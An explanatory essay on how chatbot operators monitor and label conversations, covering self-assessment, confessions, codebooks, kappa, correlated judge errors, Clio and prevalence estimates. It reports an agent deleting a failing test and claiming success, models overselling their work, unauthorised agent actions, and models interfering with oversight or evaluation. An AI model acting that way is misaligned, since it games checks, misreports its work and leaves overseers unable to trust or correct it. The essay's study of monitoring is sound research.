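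Suppose Claude has 1,000 conversations with dangerous requests, refuses 900 and wrongly helps with 100. Its assessment catches 78% of them and misses 220. If the misses were unrelated to how Claude replied, 22 of the 100 harmful answers would go unnoticed. But whatever led Claude to help may also lead it to call the conversation harmless. All 100 harmful answers could then be among the 220 misses, and the monitor would catch none of them while still catching 78% of the conversations overall. At the 94% reported for high-priority cases, it would miss only 60 conversations, so it would catch at least 40 of the 100 harmful answers.

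The truth is probably between these extremes. A model can help with the third turn because the question looks innocent, then notice the pattern when told to review the whole conversation. Each assessment in Anthropic's records includes whether Claude refused, so calculating the agreement rate separately for refusals and answers could show how often this happens.

A user who has misled a model might also cause it to repeat its mistake when it assesses the conversation. O'Shei raised this objection to self-assessment. He expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed limits that the model can't override, and to rely on self-assessment mainly for subtle patterns across turns.

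The model may also lack the relevant knowledge. If Claude hasn't learned that two harmless-sounding chemicals are dangerous together, it will answer a question about them and then fail to flag the conversation, even though nobody has deceived it. The teacher may have the same gap, in which case neither training nor a comparison with a similar classifier would reveal it, but a specialist or a differently trained model might.

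### Admitting a fault

Sometimes the model does something wrong when the user has not, as when the agent in Transluce's study removed a test and reported success. An assessment of only whether the request was harmful should find that it was not, but the user needs the agent to admit what it did.

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to make such admissions, which they call *confessions*. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as one of the precursors of self-assessment. Both methods ask the model for a statement after it has finished, but a confession is about the model's own rule-breaking, and it may benefit from answering falsely.

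The improvement in self-reporting comes from training. Suppose an agent gets one point when a grader accepts its work, and it deletes a failing test. If it keeps the point by staying quiet but loses it by admitting the deletion, the trainers have taught it to stay quiet next time. Training a model to confess therefore must not reduce its task reward for an honest admission.

A separate reward for confessions would avoid that penalty, but it creates a new choice. Suppose a true confession earns 1 point, a false one costs c points, and silence earns nothing. A model that puts the probability of its own fault at q gains on average by confessing if

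q × 1 − (1 − q) × c > 0, which means q > c ÷ (1 + c).

With c = 1, the model should confess whenever a fault is more likely than not. With c = 9, it should confess only when it is more than 90% sure, so it would make fewer false confessions but stay silent about more doubtful cases. Trainers would have to choose this balance, much as an operator chooses a classifier's threshold.

Anyone who rewards a model for confessing would also have to know when a confession is true. If the model says it deleted a test, the log will show the command. A stated motive, such as "I deleted it because I wanted to finish quickly", is much harder to verify, and rewarding it might only teach the model which motives its graders find convincing. Even a perfectly honest model would leave out mistakes it hasn't noticed.

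Anthropic's system does catch some misconduct by the model itself. 凤凰网 reports that in several agent applications, Claude took actions the user hadn't authorised, and self-assessment recorded them. These cases are encouraging, but an agent that oversteps while trying to finish a task may have no reason to hide it, so they don't show what would happen with a model that did. A model able to deceive people in its reply could also lie in its assessment, according to the same article.

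Anthropic treats this as a risk. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes the registration statement that the company filed in October 2026 before its planned stock market listing. In the filing, Anthropic reports incidents in which AI models, some of them its own, tried to interfere with the mechanisms used to evaluate, grade or oversee models. It also warns that monitoring may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour and doesn't cover every deployment. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and these warnings don't include how often the incidents happen. But the warnings are harder to dismiss because some of them describe incidents that have already happened.

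### Does a model go easy on itself?

A model can judge its own work too kindly without being deceptive. In the maths experiment by Lachenmaier and colleagues, GPT-4o looked lenient because it stood by most of its wrong answers. But the DeepSeek model gave up many correct answers, so asking a model to think again can also make it too severe. Transluce found models overselling their work in coding sessions, which is closer to what most people mean by leniency.

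Neither result settles whether a model favours its own replies. GPT-4o may have kept its wrong answers because it couldn't solve the problems, and it might have accepted the same answers from anyone else. To measure favouritism, a researcher needs to have two models each judge both models' replies. The table shows invented results for replies that people have already labelled harmful.

| Judge | Harmful replies by model A that it passes | Harmful replies by model B that it passes |
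|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 15% |
| Model B | 20% | 15% |

Model A passes its own harmful replies twice as often as model B's, a difference of 15 percentage points. But model B also passes A's harmful replies more often than its own, by 5 points, so A's seem to be harder to recognise as harmful. The remaining 10 points might come from favouritism or from gaps in A's knowledge, which would affect both its replies and its verdicts. The researcher could separate the two by showing model A its own replies under another model's name, which should remove any favouritism that depends on the name but not the effect of a gap in knowledge.

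Claude's self-assessment may be less exposed to this problem than a confession, because Claude can call the man's request harmful without criticising its own reply. Leniency is more likely in the note on whether it refused. Suppose Claude had declined to name the city in the balcony picture but remarked that the tiles looked Portuguese. A lenient self-assessment might record this as a refusal, and the reviewer might then put the case aside, even though the man had learned which country to search.

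## Can observation be kept apart from interpretation?

In the balcony example, the log would contain the remark about Portuguese tiles regardless of how anyone labelled the reply. Calling the reply a refusal is a judgement, and two careful reviewers could disagree on it. Many of the figures that operators publish are counts of such judgements, so it matters how much a label depends on the conversation and how much on whoever assigned it.

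### One conversation at three levels

Suppose a user writes late at night that their mother has come home from hospital with new sleeping tablets, and asks how many she can take. The model gives the number on the packet. The user replies that their mother is still awake and asks for the maximum. The model suggests calling a pharmacist, and the user asks for the maximum again.

| Level | What goes on file | What this step adds or drops |
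|---|---|---|
| Stored text | The messages, word for word, with their times | Drops pauses, deleted drafts and everything that happened off the screen |
| Description | "The user asks for a dosage three times." | Adds the decision that three different questions ask for the same thing, and drops the mother |
| Interpretation | "The user intends self-harm." | Adds a motive, and the belief that the mother is a cover story |

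The description is true, and anyone with the log can check it. Two other descriptions are equally true: the user asked once for a normal dose and twice for the limit, and the user repeated a question the model hadn't answered. The original description sounds alarming, while the last sounds like a complaint about the chatbot, so showing a reviewer only one of them influences the reviewer's judgment.

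The step to the interpretation is much bigger because it relies on a general belief about people who press for a maximum. The same messages fit an exhausted carer just as well. Rereading the three questions won't settle the matter, but more evidence might, such as an earlier chat about the mother's operation.

Doctors also have to choose how much interpretation to include in a report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of an investigator who sees a patient with a fever and red spots, and who might report spots, measles symptoms or measles. Which report is justified depends on the procedure that defines each term.

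### The case against a clean line

Some philosophers argue that even the lowest level involves interpretation. In 1958, Norwood Russell Hanson called seeing "theory-laden" because what people already know shapes what they observe. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011), a blog post that quotes the passage, calls the claim rather vague.

Thomas Kuhn developed this idea in 1962. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. People reported an ordinary red four and needed repeated exposures before they described the card correctly. Kuhn also argued that a theory affects what people choose to measure. A follower of Aristotle watching a pendulum would have noted the weight of the stone, the height it started from and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo measured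 the radius, the angle and the time per swing, which the Aristotelian would have ignored.

Much like the people looking at the cards, a reviewer who opens the sleeping-tablet chat because a self-harm classifier flagged it expects something dangerous. They may read "the most" as a question about a lethal dose before they notice the mention of the mother.

Elinor Ochs made a related argument about transcripts in *Transcription as Theory* (1979). She worked on child language, where gestures and other actions carry much of the meaning. The blog post *transcription as theory* (2008) explains that a transcriber can't write down every action because there are a great many, they overlap with speech without starting or stopping at the same moment, and including too many makes a transcript hard to read. Somebody therefore has to choose which to include, and Ochs argued that the choice reflects the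 researcher's goals. She also complained that researchers couldn't tell what assumptions lay behind one another's transcripts. Jane Edwards points out that even marking a pause as "short" requires deciding how long a short pause is.

Observation is easier to keep apart from interpretation in typed chats, because the software stores exactly what the user sent. A spoken conversation has to be transcribed, and a flat "I'm fine" may look the same in the transcript as a cheerful one.

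### Sessions, turns and categories

Before anyone assigns a label, operators also make choices that affect typed chats, such as what counts as a session. If the man in the stalking example had opened a new chat for his question about photographs, software that treats each chat as a session would have filed it under hobbies.

Another is how the labels for single turns combine into a label for the whole conversation. In one test in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a model judges each turn along with the dialogue before it, and the conversation counts as unsafe if any turn does. This rule is sensible for catching harm, but it makes long conversations look worse. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation has a 3% chance of being labelled unsafe if it has three turns and a 33% chance if it has forty. An operator that merged short chats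 into longer sessions would see its unsafe rate rise even if nobody behaved differently.

The categories come from a *codebook*, the written rules by which people or models assign labels. Two codebooks can treat the same reply differently. Suppose the model had declined to give the maximum and offered the number of a poisons helpline. The codebook in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) has six yes-or-no questions, one of which would record a refusal. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a codebook that gives each reply one main label and ranks "safe redirection" above "refusal", so the reply would probably count as a redirection. A separate field records whether the reply contains a refusal, but anyone comparing only the main labels with another company's refusal rate would be comparing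 different things. Somebody also has to choose what counts as similar when software groups the conversations before naming the groups, as Anthropic's Clio does.

A codebook's influence becomes harder to see once its labels train a classifier. Suppose one rule states that repeated requests for a maximum dose count as a self-harm risk:

1. Labellers apply the rule to 10,000 conversations.
2. A classifier learns to reproduce their labels.
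3. It gives the sleeping-tablet chat a score of 0.9.
4. A monthly report announces that self-harm conversations rose by 12%.

The 0.9 is an estimate of how a labeller following that rule would mark the chat. By the fourth step, it looks like a measurement of the user's state of mind. If an analyst then finds that the high-scoring chats are full of repeated questions about doses, this is because the classifier scored them by that rule, though it may seem to confirm that the rule is right.

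In real datasets, a record's label can depend on the codebook. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) uses ASSEBench, in which 1,476 records of agents at work have both a strict and a lenient human label. The two labels differ for about a tenth of the records, and on those a classifier trained on the strict labels would learn the opposite of one trained on the lenient labels, from the same text.

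### A workable separation

None of this means that the user's intention is as easy to read off the log as the number of questions. *Theory and Observation in the Philosophy of Science*, which defends the distinction, argues that the objections show at most that nobody can draw it by treating observation as free of theory. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that an observation that rests on some theory may still give a fair test, provided it doesn't rest on the theory being tested. Counting requests for a dose, for example, requires a grasp of English and a rule about repeats, but not a theory of suicide.

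People with opposed theories have often agreed on this kind of record. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier a test in which mixing two gases changed the level of water in a tube. Priestley believed the change measured phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release. Lavoisier came to think it measured oxygen, but they went on reporting the same water levels. Two reviewers who disagree about the sleeping-tablet chat can return to the three questions in the same way. *Terminal obsession*, a chapter on the philosophy of experience, describes a similar operation called "winding back", which removes the influence of whichever theoretical term is in dispute.

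Researchers who analyse newspapers and interviews distinguish in their codebooks between *manifest* content, which is on the surface of the text, and *latent* content, which a coder has to infer. For example, "asks about the amount of a medicine" is manifest, while "feels hopeless" is latent. A chatbot operator could record the two in separate fields and have coders fill in the manifest one first. Coders would probably still disagree about hopelessness, but the operator could see that they agreed about the manifest content.

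Keeping the original text also helps, because a later team with a better codebook can relabel it. For a flagged chat at Anthropic, this is possible for two years at most.

Another safeguard is to have coders work *blind*, without information that could bias them. The encyclopedia describes an example from physics. Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes and reported them for elements where Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited and, without telling the assistants, sometimes adjusted the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen. The assistants still reported flashes at nearly the same rate, which discredited their data.

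An operator could test its reviewers in the same way by mixing unflagged chats into the queue. If the reviewers found signs of self-harm equally often in flagged and unflagged chats, they would be reacting to a chat's presence in the queue rather than to its content. Reviewers of old cases should also not know what happened later, since an arrest or a death can make an ambiguous message seem clear.

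Hiding too much context from a judge removes evidence it needs. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, the model that settles disagreements sees the reply and the earlier judges' labels, but not the prompt. This keeps it from guessing what the reply was supposed to be. The method works for judging whether a reply contains a refusal, but not whether it is dangerous. Attackers exploited this weakness in Anthropic's first output classifier, which also did not see the prompt.

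### Recording a statement without believing it

Statements by users and models pose a special problem because they are themselves interpretations. For example, the user says the tablets are for their mother, and the model may say it was uneasy.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon dealt with a similar difficulty in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They asked people to think aloud while solving problems and treated the words as behaviour that a theory has to explain, like reaction times. On their account, people can report what is in their short-term memory. Saying thoughts that are already in words changes little, and putting an image into words mainly slows people down. Asking people to explain their thinking is riskier, because it directs their attention to things they would otherwise have ignored. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have done so badly when asked about the stockings partly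 because they had never noticed the cause and so couldn't remember it.

Critics doubt that people think the same way when they have to talk, and the method misses mental processes that never reach attention. Coding the recording also requires interpretation, because someone has to decide whether a mumbled "so that leaves four" reflects a subtraction or a memory.

Ericsson and Simon's trust in thinking aloud depended on a theory of human memory. A model's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, and an explanation given after the reply resembles the riskier kind of report. However, no comparable theory guarantees that whatever determines a model's answer passes through its written reasoning. In the experiments with planted hints, what determined the answer was often missing from that reasoning.

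Daniel Dennett proposed a more neutral procedure, which he called *heterophenomenology* and set out at length in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). The investigator records what a subject says and works out how things seem to that subject, without yet deciding whether any of it is true. Similarly, readers of a novel can agree on what Sherlock Holmes did without believing that he existed. The investigator then looks for the best explanation of why the subject said those things, which may be that they are true.

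A log entry written by this rule would read "the user states that the tablets are for their mother" and "the model states that it was uneasy". Both sentences would still be accurate if the mother turned out to be invented. The rule also prevents the opposite mistake of writing "the user claims to have a mother", which adds a suspicion that isn't in the text.

Dennett's procedure isn't completely neutral, because an investigator has to assume that a speaker means something by the sounds before treating them as statements. Dennett accepted this, and the assumption is safe for people. But whether a language model means anything by its words is part of what is in dispute, so a reviewer who writes "the model states that it was uneasy" may already be conceding too much. "The reply contains the words 'I was uneasy'" is clumsy but safer. Some philosophers, including David Chalmers, also object that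 a science of consciousness has to explain experiences themselves and not only what people say about them, but this matters little to someone reviewing chats.

At some point, reviewers also have to stop being neutral about what a user writes. When a woman in Florida wrote that she had got a new gun, Anthropic's reviewers could record her words without believing them, but they still had to decide whether to call the police.

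### Ninety per cent agreement

Researchers usually test a codebook by giving the same conversations to two coders and comparing their labels. Suppose they read 100 conversations:

| | Coder B flags | Coder B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A passes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But each coder passes 90% of the conversations, so they would agree on most of them even if they flagged at random. Both would pass a conversation by chance 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and flag it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82%. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the coders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

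kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 0.44 describes these coders more fairly than their 90% raw agreement does, because between them they flagged 15 conversations and agreed on only five of those. If they had both flagged 45, both passed 45 and split on the same ten, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. If coder A had passed everything and coder B had flagged five, they would have agreed 95% of the time with a kappa of zero.

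Reports that give only raw agreement are hard to judge because raters sometimes agree by chance. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed up to 77% of the time. If two raters choose between two verdicts and use them equally often, 77% agreement gives 0.54 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. If both favor the same verdict and each uses it for 80% of the replies, kappa is only 0.28.

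Kappa depends on how common the harm is, as well as on how reliably coders identify it. Suppose two coders each catch 90% of harmful conversations, wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones and make their errors independently. Their kappa is 0.72 if half of the conversations are harmful but only 0.23 if 2% are, even though their error rates are the same in both cases. A low kappa on rare harm may therefore be poor evidence about the quality of the codebook, and operators should compare kappas only between samples with similar shares of harm.

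Even perfect agreement between coders (a kappa of 1) shows only that they can apply the codebook consistently, not that the labels are right. Two coders who faithfully apply the rule about repeated requests for a maximum dose will flag the same conversations, including those in which an exhausted carer keeps asking. Checking whether the codebook identifies people at risk requires other evidence, such as clinical interviews with some of the users.

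### When the coders are models

People who label conversations bring different lives and opinions to the work, so some of their mistakes cancel out. Models have often learned from similar text by similar methods. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often model judges go wrong on the same examples. They convert the result into an effective number of independent judges:

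effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The correlation was 0.206, so the panel was worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges.

Better models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each chose the better of two replies 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. When the two judges agree, they are wrong about 5% of the time. This is better than the 8% for a single judge, but independent judges that agreed would be wrong less than 0.8% of the time.

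The three models did considerably worse on 300 pairs of replies from a safety dataset. They averaged 71% accuracy individually, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Weaker open models made different errors, and a mixed panel of 11 that included them reached 71.3%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar pattern on a language task unrelated to safety. For each item, 100 people had already judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong at once. The human majority can also be wrong, though, especially on items that divided people.

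It isn't clear how much an operator gains by choosing a judge from another company. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier models from one company and from several. Either way, Claude's 78% agreement with a stronger classifier would be better evidence if the comparison labels came from people, or at least from a model with noticeably different errors.

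### The same question in other words

Rewording a rule can change how a model judge applies it, whereas a human coder who has understood the rule will usually apply it the same way. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged six models' replies to 400 harmful requests, once with each prompt. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt.

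Asking the judge to assess each claim separately, instead of giving an overall verdict, made little difference. But rephrasing a prompt without changing its type shifted results by up to 20.1 percentage points. Zhang noticed that the strictest versions described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". This can't be the whole explanation, because the corresponding versions with no such description were also the strictest of their type.

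The prompt's effect on the share of replies judged harmful varied a lot between subjects. For copyright, the share changed by as much as 39.6 percentage points depending on the prompt, which makes sense because people also disagree about whether a paraphrase is an infringement. For chemical and biological weapons, it changed by at most 4.3 points. For harassment, the judge found no harmful replies under any prompt, which is little evidence that its judgments on that subject are stable. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which of the 12 prompts was right.

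Some disagreement between prompts is only noise, because a judge may change its verdict when it gets the identical prompt twice. Weng and colleagues allowed for this by calculating

excess flips = verdicts that change after rewording − verdicts that change on a rerun.

Researchers reworded a safety policy for judging AI agents, and three people checked that each new version kept the same meaning. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes due to noise. Across all the equivalent rewordings, three of the four small judge models showed a clear effect. In one case, the judge called an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request unsafe every time under the original policy, but safe when an irrelevant exception came first.

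Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. It changed 32 to 71% of them, nearly all from unsafe to safe. They conclude that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but their figures suggest that meaningful changes have several times the effect. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often after rewordings that kept the meaning than it did on reruns. Of the changes after rewording, 31% were on clear cases, but ordinary noise could account for them.

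The kind of answer a judge has to give also affects how sensitive it is to the wording of its instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". After subtracting the noise, rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points on questions of fact and by 18.1 points on 1-to-5 ratings of a summary. When they merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. None of the tasks was about safety, but the result is a reason for caution with scales of severity or priority, where a different phrasing can turn a 3 into a 4.

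A very noisy judge can seem unaffected by rewording because its ratings are already inconsistent. One DeepSeek model gave the same rating only 63% of the time when the instruction stayed the same, and 62.8% when it was reworded. Bellibatlu and colleagues also note that a perfectly stable judge may be consistently wrong, since their score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

An operator can mistake the effect of a changed prompt for a trend among users. Suppose the share of chats labelled as self-harm rises from 0.15% in May to 0.20% in June, and an engineer tidied up the judge's prompt on 1 June. The operator can't tell from the two figures whether users changed or only the prompt did. It can find out by running the new prompt on a sample of the May chats, if it stored the prompt version with each label and still has the text of the chats. If it deletes chats after 30 days, it has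 to do this before the end of June.

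## What do conversations read in bulk show?

Operators also study logs from all their users together to learn what people use a chatbot for, which new kinds of misuse are spreading, and how many users seem to be in trouble. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to answer such questions without having people read the chats.

### From a chat to a cluster

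Clio works through a large sample of conversations in six steps:

1. A small Claude model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants overall. The answer can be at most two sentences long and must leave out names.
2. Software turns each of these summaries into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers.
3. It sorts the embeddings into clusters of similar requests.
4. A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a name and description that set the cluster apart.
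5. Claude groups the clusters under broader headings, and those under broader ones still.
6. The system drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a further prompt removes any whose description could identify a person or small group.

The sorting in step 3 uses a standard method called *k-means*. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats. This reduces

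total = sum over all summaries of (distance from the summary to its centre)².

Anthropic doesn't publish k, because spammers could use it to work out how large a campaign can grow before it forms its own cluster.

For step 5, the number of clusters shrinks by a constant factor from one level to the next:

factor = (clusters at the top ÷ clusters at the bottom)^(1 ÷ (levels − 1)).

If a hierarchy has three levels, with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, each level has (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1 times as many clusters as the one below it, so the middle level has 100. Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

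The privacy steps seem to work well. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a Claude-based auditor found identifying details in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, however, it leaves out step 6 and can trace results back to accounts, though only a few authorised staff see the results. In one such run, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and removed them.

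Clio is much less useful for finding one dangerous person. The invented chat about the former girlfriend would probably end up among thousands of requests for help with letters about debts, because k-means assigns every summary to a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't find rare patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

### How well it sorts

To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 subjects. It placed 94% of the conversations under the correct subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about 18 disturbing subjects, such as drug manufacturing, it got 84% right. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to write or discuss such material and partly to overlap between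 subjects.

The test was fairly easy for Clio because Claude wrote the conversations as well as summarising and filing them, and because Clio had the list of correct subjects. Without that list, Clio filed many questions about geopolitics under a heading that combined complex topics with technology problems.

People also checked 200 real conversations and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long chats on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. An error rate of a few per cent hardly affects the finding that web and mobile app development made up over 10% of use, but it would greatly affect an estimate of something that happens in one chat in a thousand.

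The researchers then used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude gave each of 500,000 conversations a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The classifiers wrongly flagged many job applications, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

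These are useful leads for an engineer, but the correlation is weak evidence about individual chats. If the classifiers flag ten chats in a cluster of 100 and Claude finds ten different ones concerning, the cluster averages still match. The researchers also treated Claude's score as the truth. On the 200 conversations that people also rated, Claude's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.84, which makes it a reasonable but imperfect standard.

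### What the prompts decide

Tamkin and colleagues present Clio as a way to find things that nobody thought to look for. It does need fewer categories in advance than a classifier, but its prompts, which they published, still settle a good deal:

- The main question asks for the user's "overall request", so a chat that moves from a debt to a photograph becomes one request.
- The instructions for naming clusters tell Claude to assume neither good nor bad faith. But those for building the hierarchy add that names that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred".
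- Claude must put every cluster under some broader heading, even if none fits.
- The scale for concern gives a heated but civil debate about politics as an example of a 2, one step above harmless.

Because of that last example, the average concern score could rise before an election even without any misuse. The sampling method has a similar effect. Some analyses started from a random sample of Claude's replies, which makes long conversations more likely to be included, while others sampled conversations directly.

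Microsoft's Semantic Telemetry project labels sampled chats in near real time. If the labels stay the same from week to week, an analyst can quickly see that a known topic is growing, which is harder with Clio because each run may draw its clusters differently. But a fixed set of labels can't reveal a topic that nobody included. Suri and colleagues, whom Tamkin and colleagues cite, started from the chats instead and derived 25 broad categories of use from 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

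Anthropic itself has since moved partly towards fixed labels. In its study of disempowerment, described below, a newer Claude model first rates each chat against written definitions, and Clio is still used to cluster and summarise the chats. The ratings let the researchers count things they had already decided to look for.

### Over a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of weekly users in three such categories: 0.07% for psychosis or mania, 0.15% for suicidal planning, and 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It estimated that 0.03% of messages showed this attachment, which could be, for example, an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships or obligations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the shares of users into numbers of people. With about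 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. One person can be in more than one group, so the three numbers can't simply be added up.

OpenAI based these labels on detailed written guides, which outside mental health experts reviewed. It didn't say how many conversations it sampled or how often its system was wrong. The clinicians' 71 to 77% agreement doesn't measure how accurate these estimates are, because the clinicians judged the quality of more than 1,800 replies, not whether users showed signs of mania.

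The system detects wording that matches a guide. "I haven't slept for four days and I have finally understood everything" might come from a person in a manic episode, a novelist or a new parent who is joking. OpenAI's phrase "possible signs" is suitably careful, but the qualification tends to be dropped when the figure is restated as a number of people.

### When false flags make up the number

Rare categories have another problem, which OpenAI acknowledges: small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. The errors that make most flags for a rare harm wrong also distort any estimate of how common the harm is, because the system reports

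reported rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate).

Suppose a system flags 0.15% of users for signs of suicidal planning and catches 80% of the users who really show them. The table shows how the true rate depends on the false-positive rate, which OpenAI's post doesn't include.

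| Harmless users wrongly flagged | True rate | People, out of 800 million | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.175% | 1.4 million | 7% |
| 0.05% | 0.125% | 1.0 million | 33% |
| 0.10% | 0.063% | 0.5 million | 67% |
| 0.14% | 0.013% | 0.1 million | 93% |

In every row, the system is right about more than 99.8% of harmless users, and the headline would be the same in all four cases. The true number could also be higher than the reported one, as in the first row, because the system misses some people.

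False flags also add up over a user's messages, as they do over the turns of a long conversation. If the system wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and one flag in a week is enough to count a user, then someone who sends 100 harmless messages that week has about a 0.1% chance of being counted by mistake. Such errors would account for two thirds of a reported rate of 0.15% of users. OpenAI may well have corrected for them or required stronger evidence, but outsiders can't tell from the published figures.

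### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how a chatbot might affect a user's judgement. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each of these. For example, a chat has severe potential for distorting reality if Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.

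The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out chats that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and chats in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure.

Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 chats. Severe potential for handing moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude was less common, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. A similar chatbot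 with fewer programmers as users would presumably have a higher overall rate.

The researchers report that over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human rating. This is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", the level the headline figures are based on. The screening step also missed a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

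In some chats, the user's own words suggested that the potential had become real. Sharma and colleagues estimate that this happened in 0.048% of conversations for distorted beliefs (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.052%) and 0.018% for actions. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote that they regretted it. The confidence interval reflects only sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if Opus had misread half of the chats. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something often don't return to tell the chatbot, and they warn against treating their figures as precise.

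Distorted beliefs are especially hard to identify from a transcript, because the rater has to know what is true. In one cluster, users made elaborate claims of persecution, and Claude confirmed them with phrases such as "this is stalking". Most of these claims may well have been delusions, but a similar claim could be true. If the former girlfriend in the invented example told Claude that a man she had blocked was working out where she lived from a photograph of her balcony, Claude would be right to take her seriously. A rater who saw only her side might mistakenly record that Claude had encouraged a delusion of persecution.

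The study's descriptions of behaviour are also several steps removed from the chats. Opus summarised each relevant conversation, software clustered the summaries, a model described each cluster, and Opus then labelled the descriptions. The finding that flattering agreement was the most common way of distorting reality is based on labels for 132 such descriptions, which cover 7,200 conversations. The quotations in the descriptions are illustrative, not verbatim. The researchers noticed that descriptions sometimes misrepresented the underlying chats. For example, one cluster described as users who treated Claude as their master also included users who made Claude call them master.

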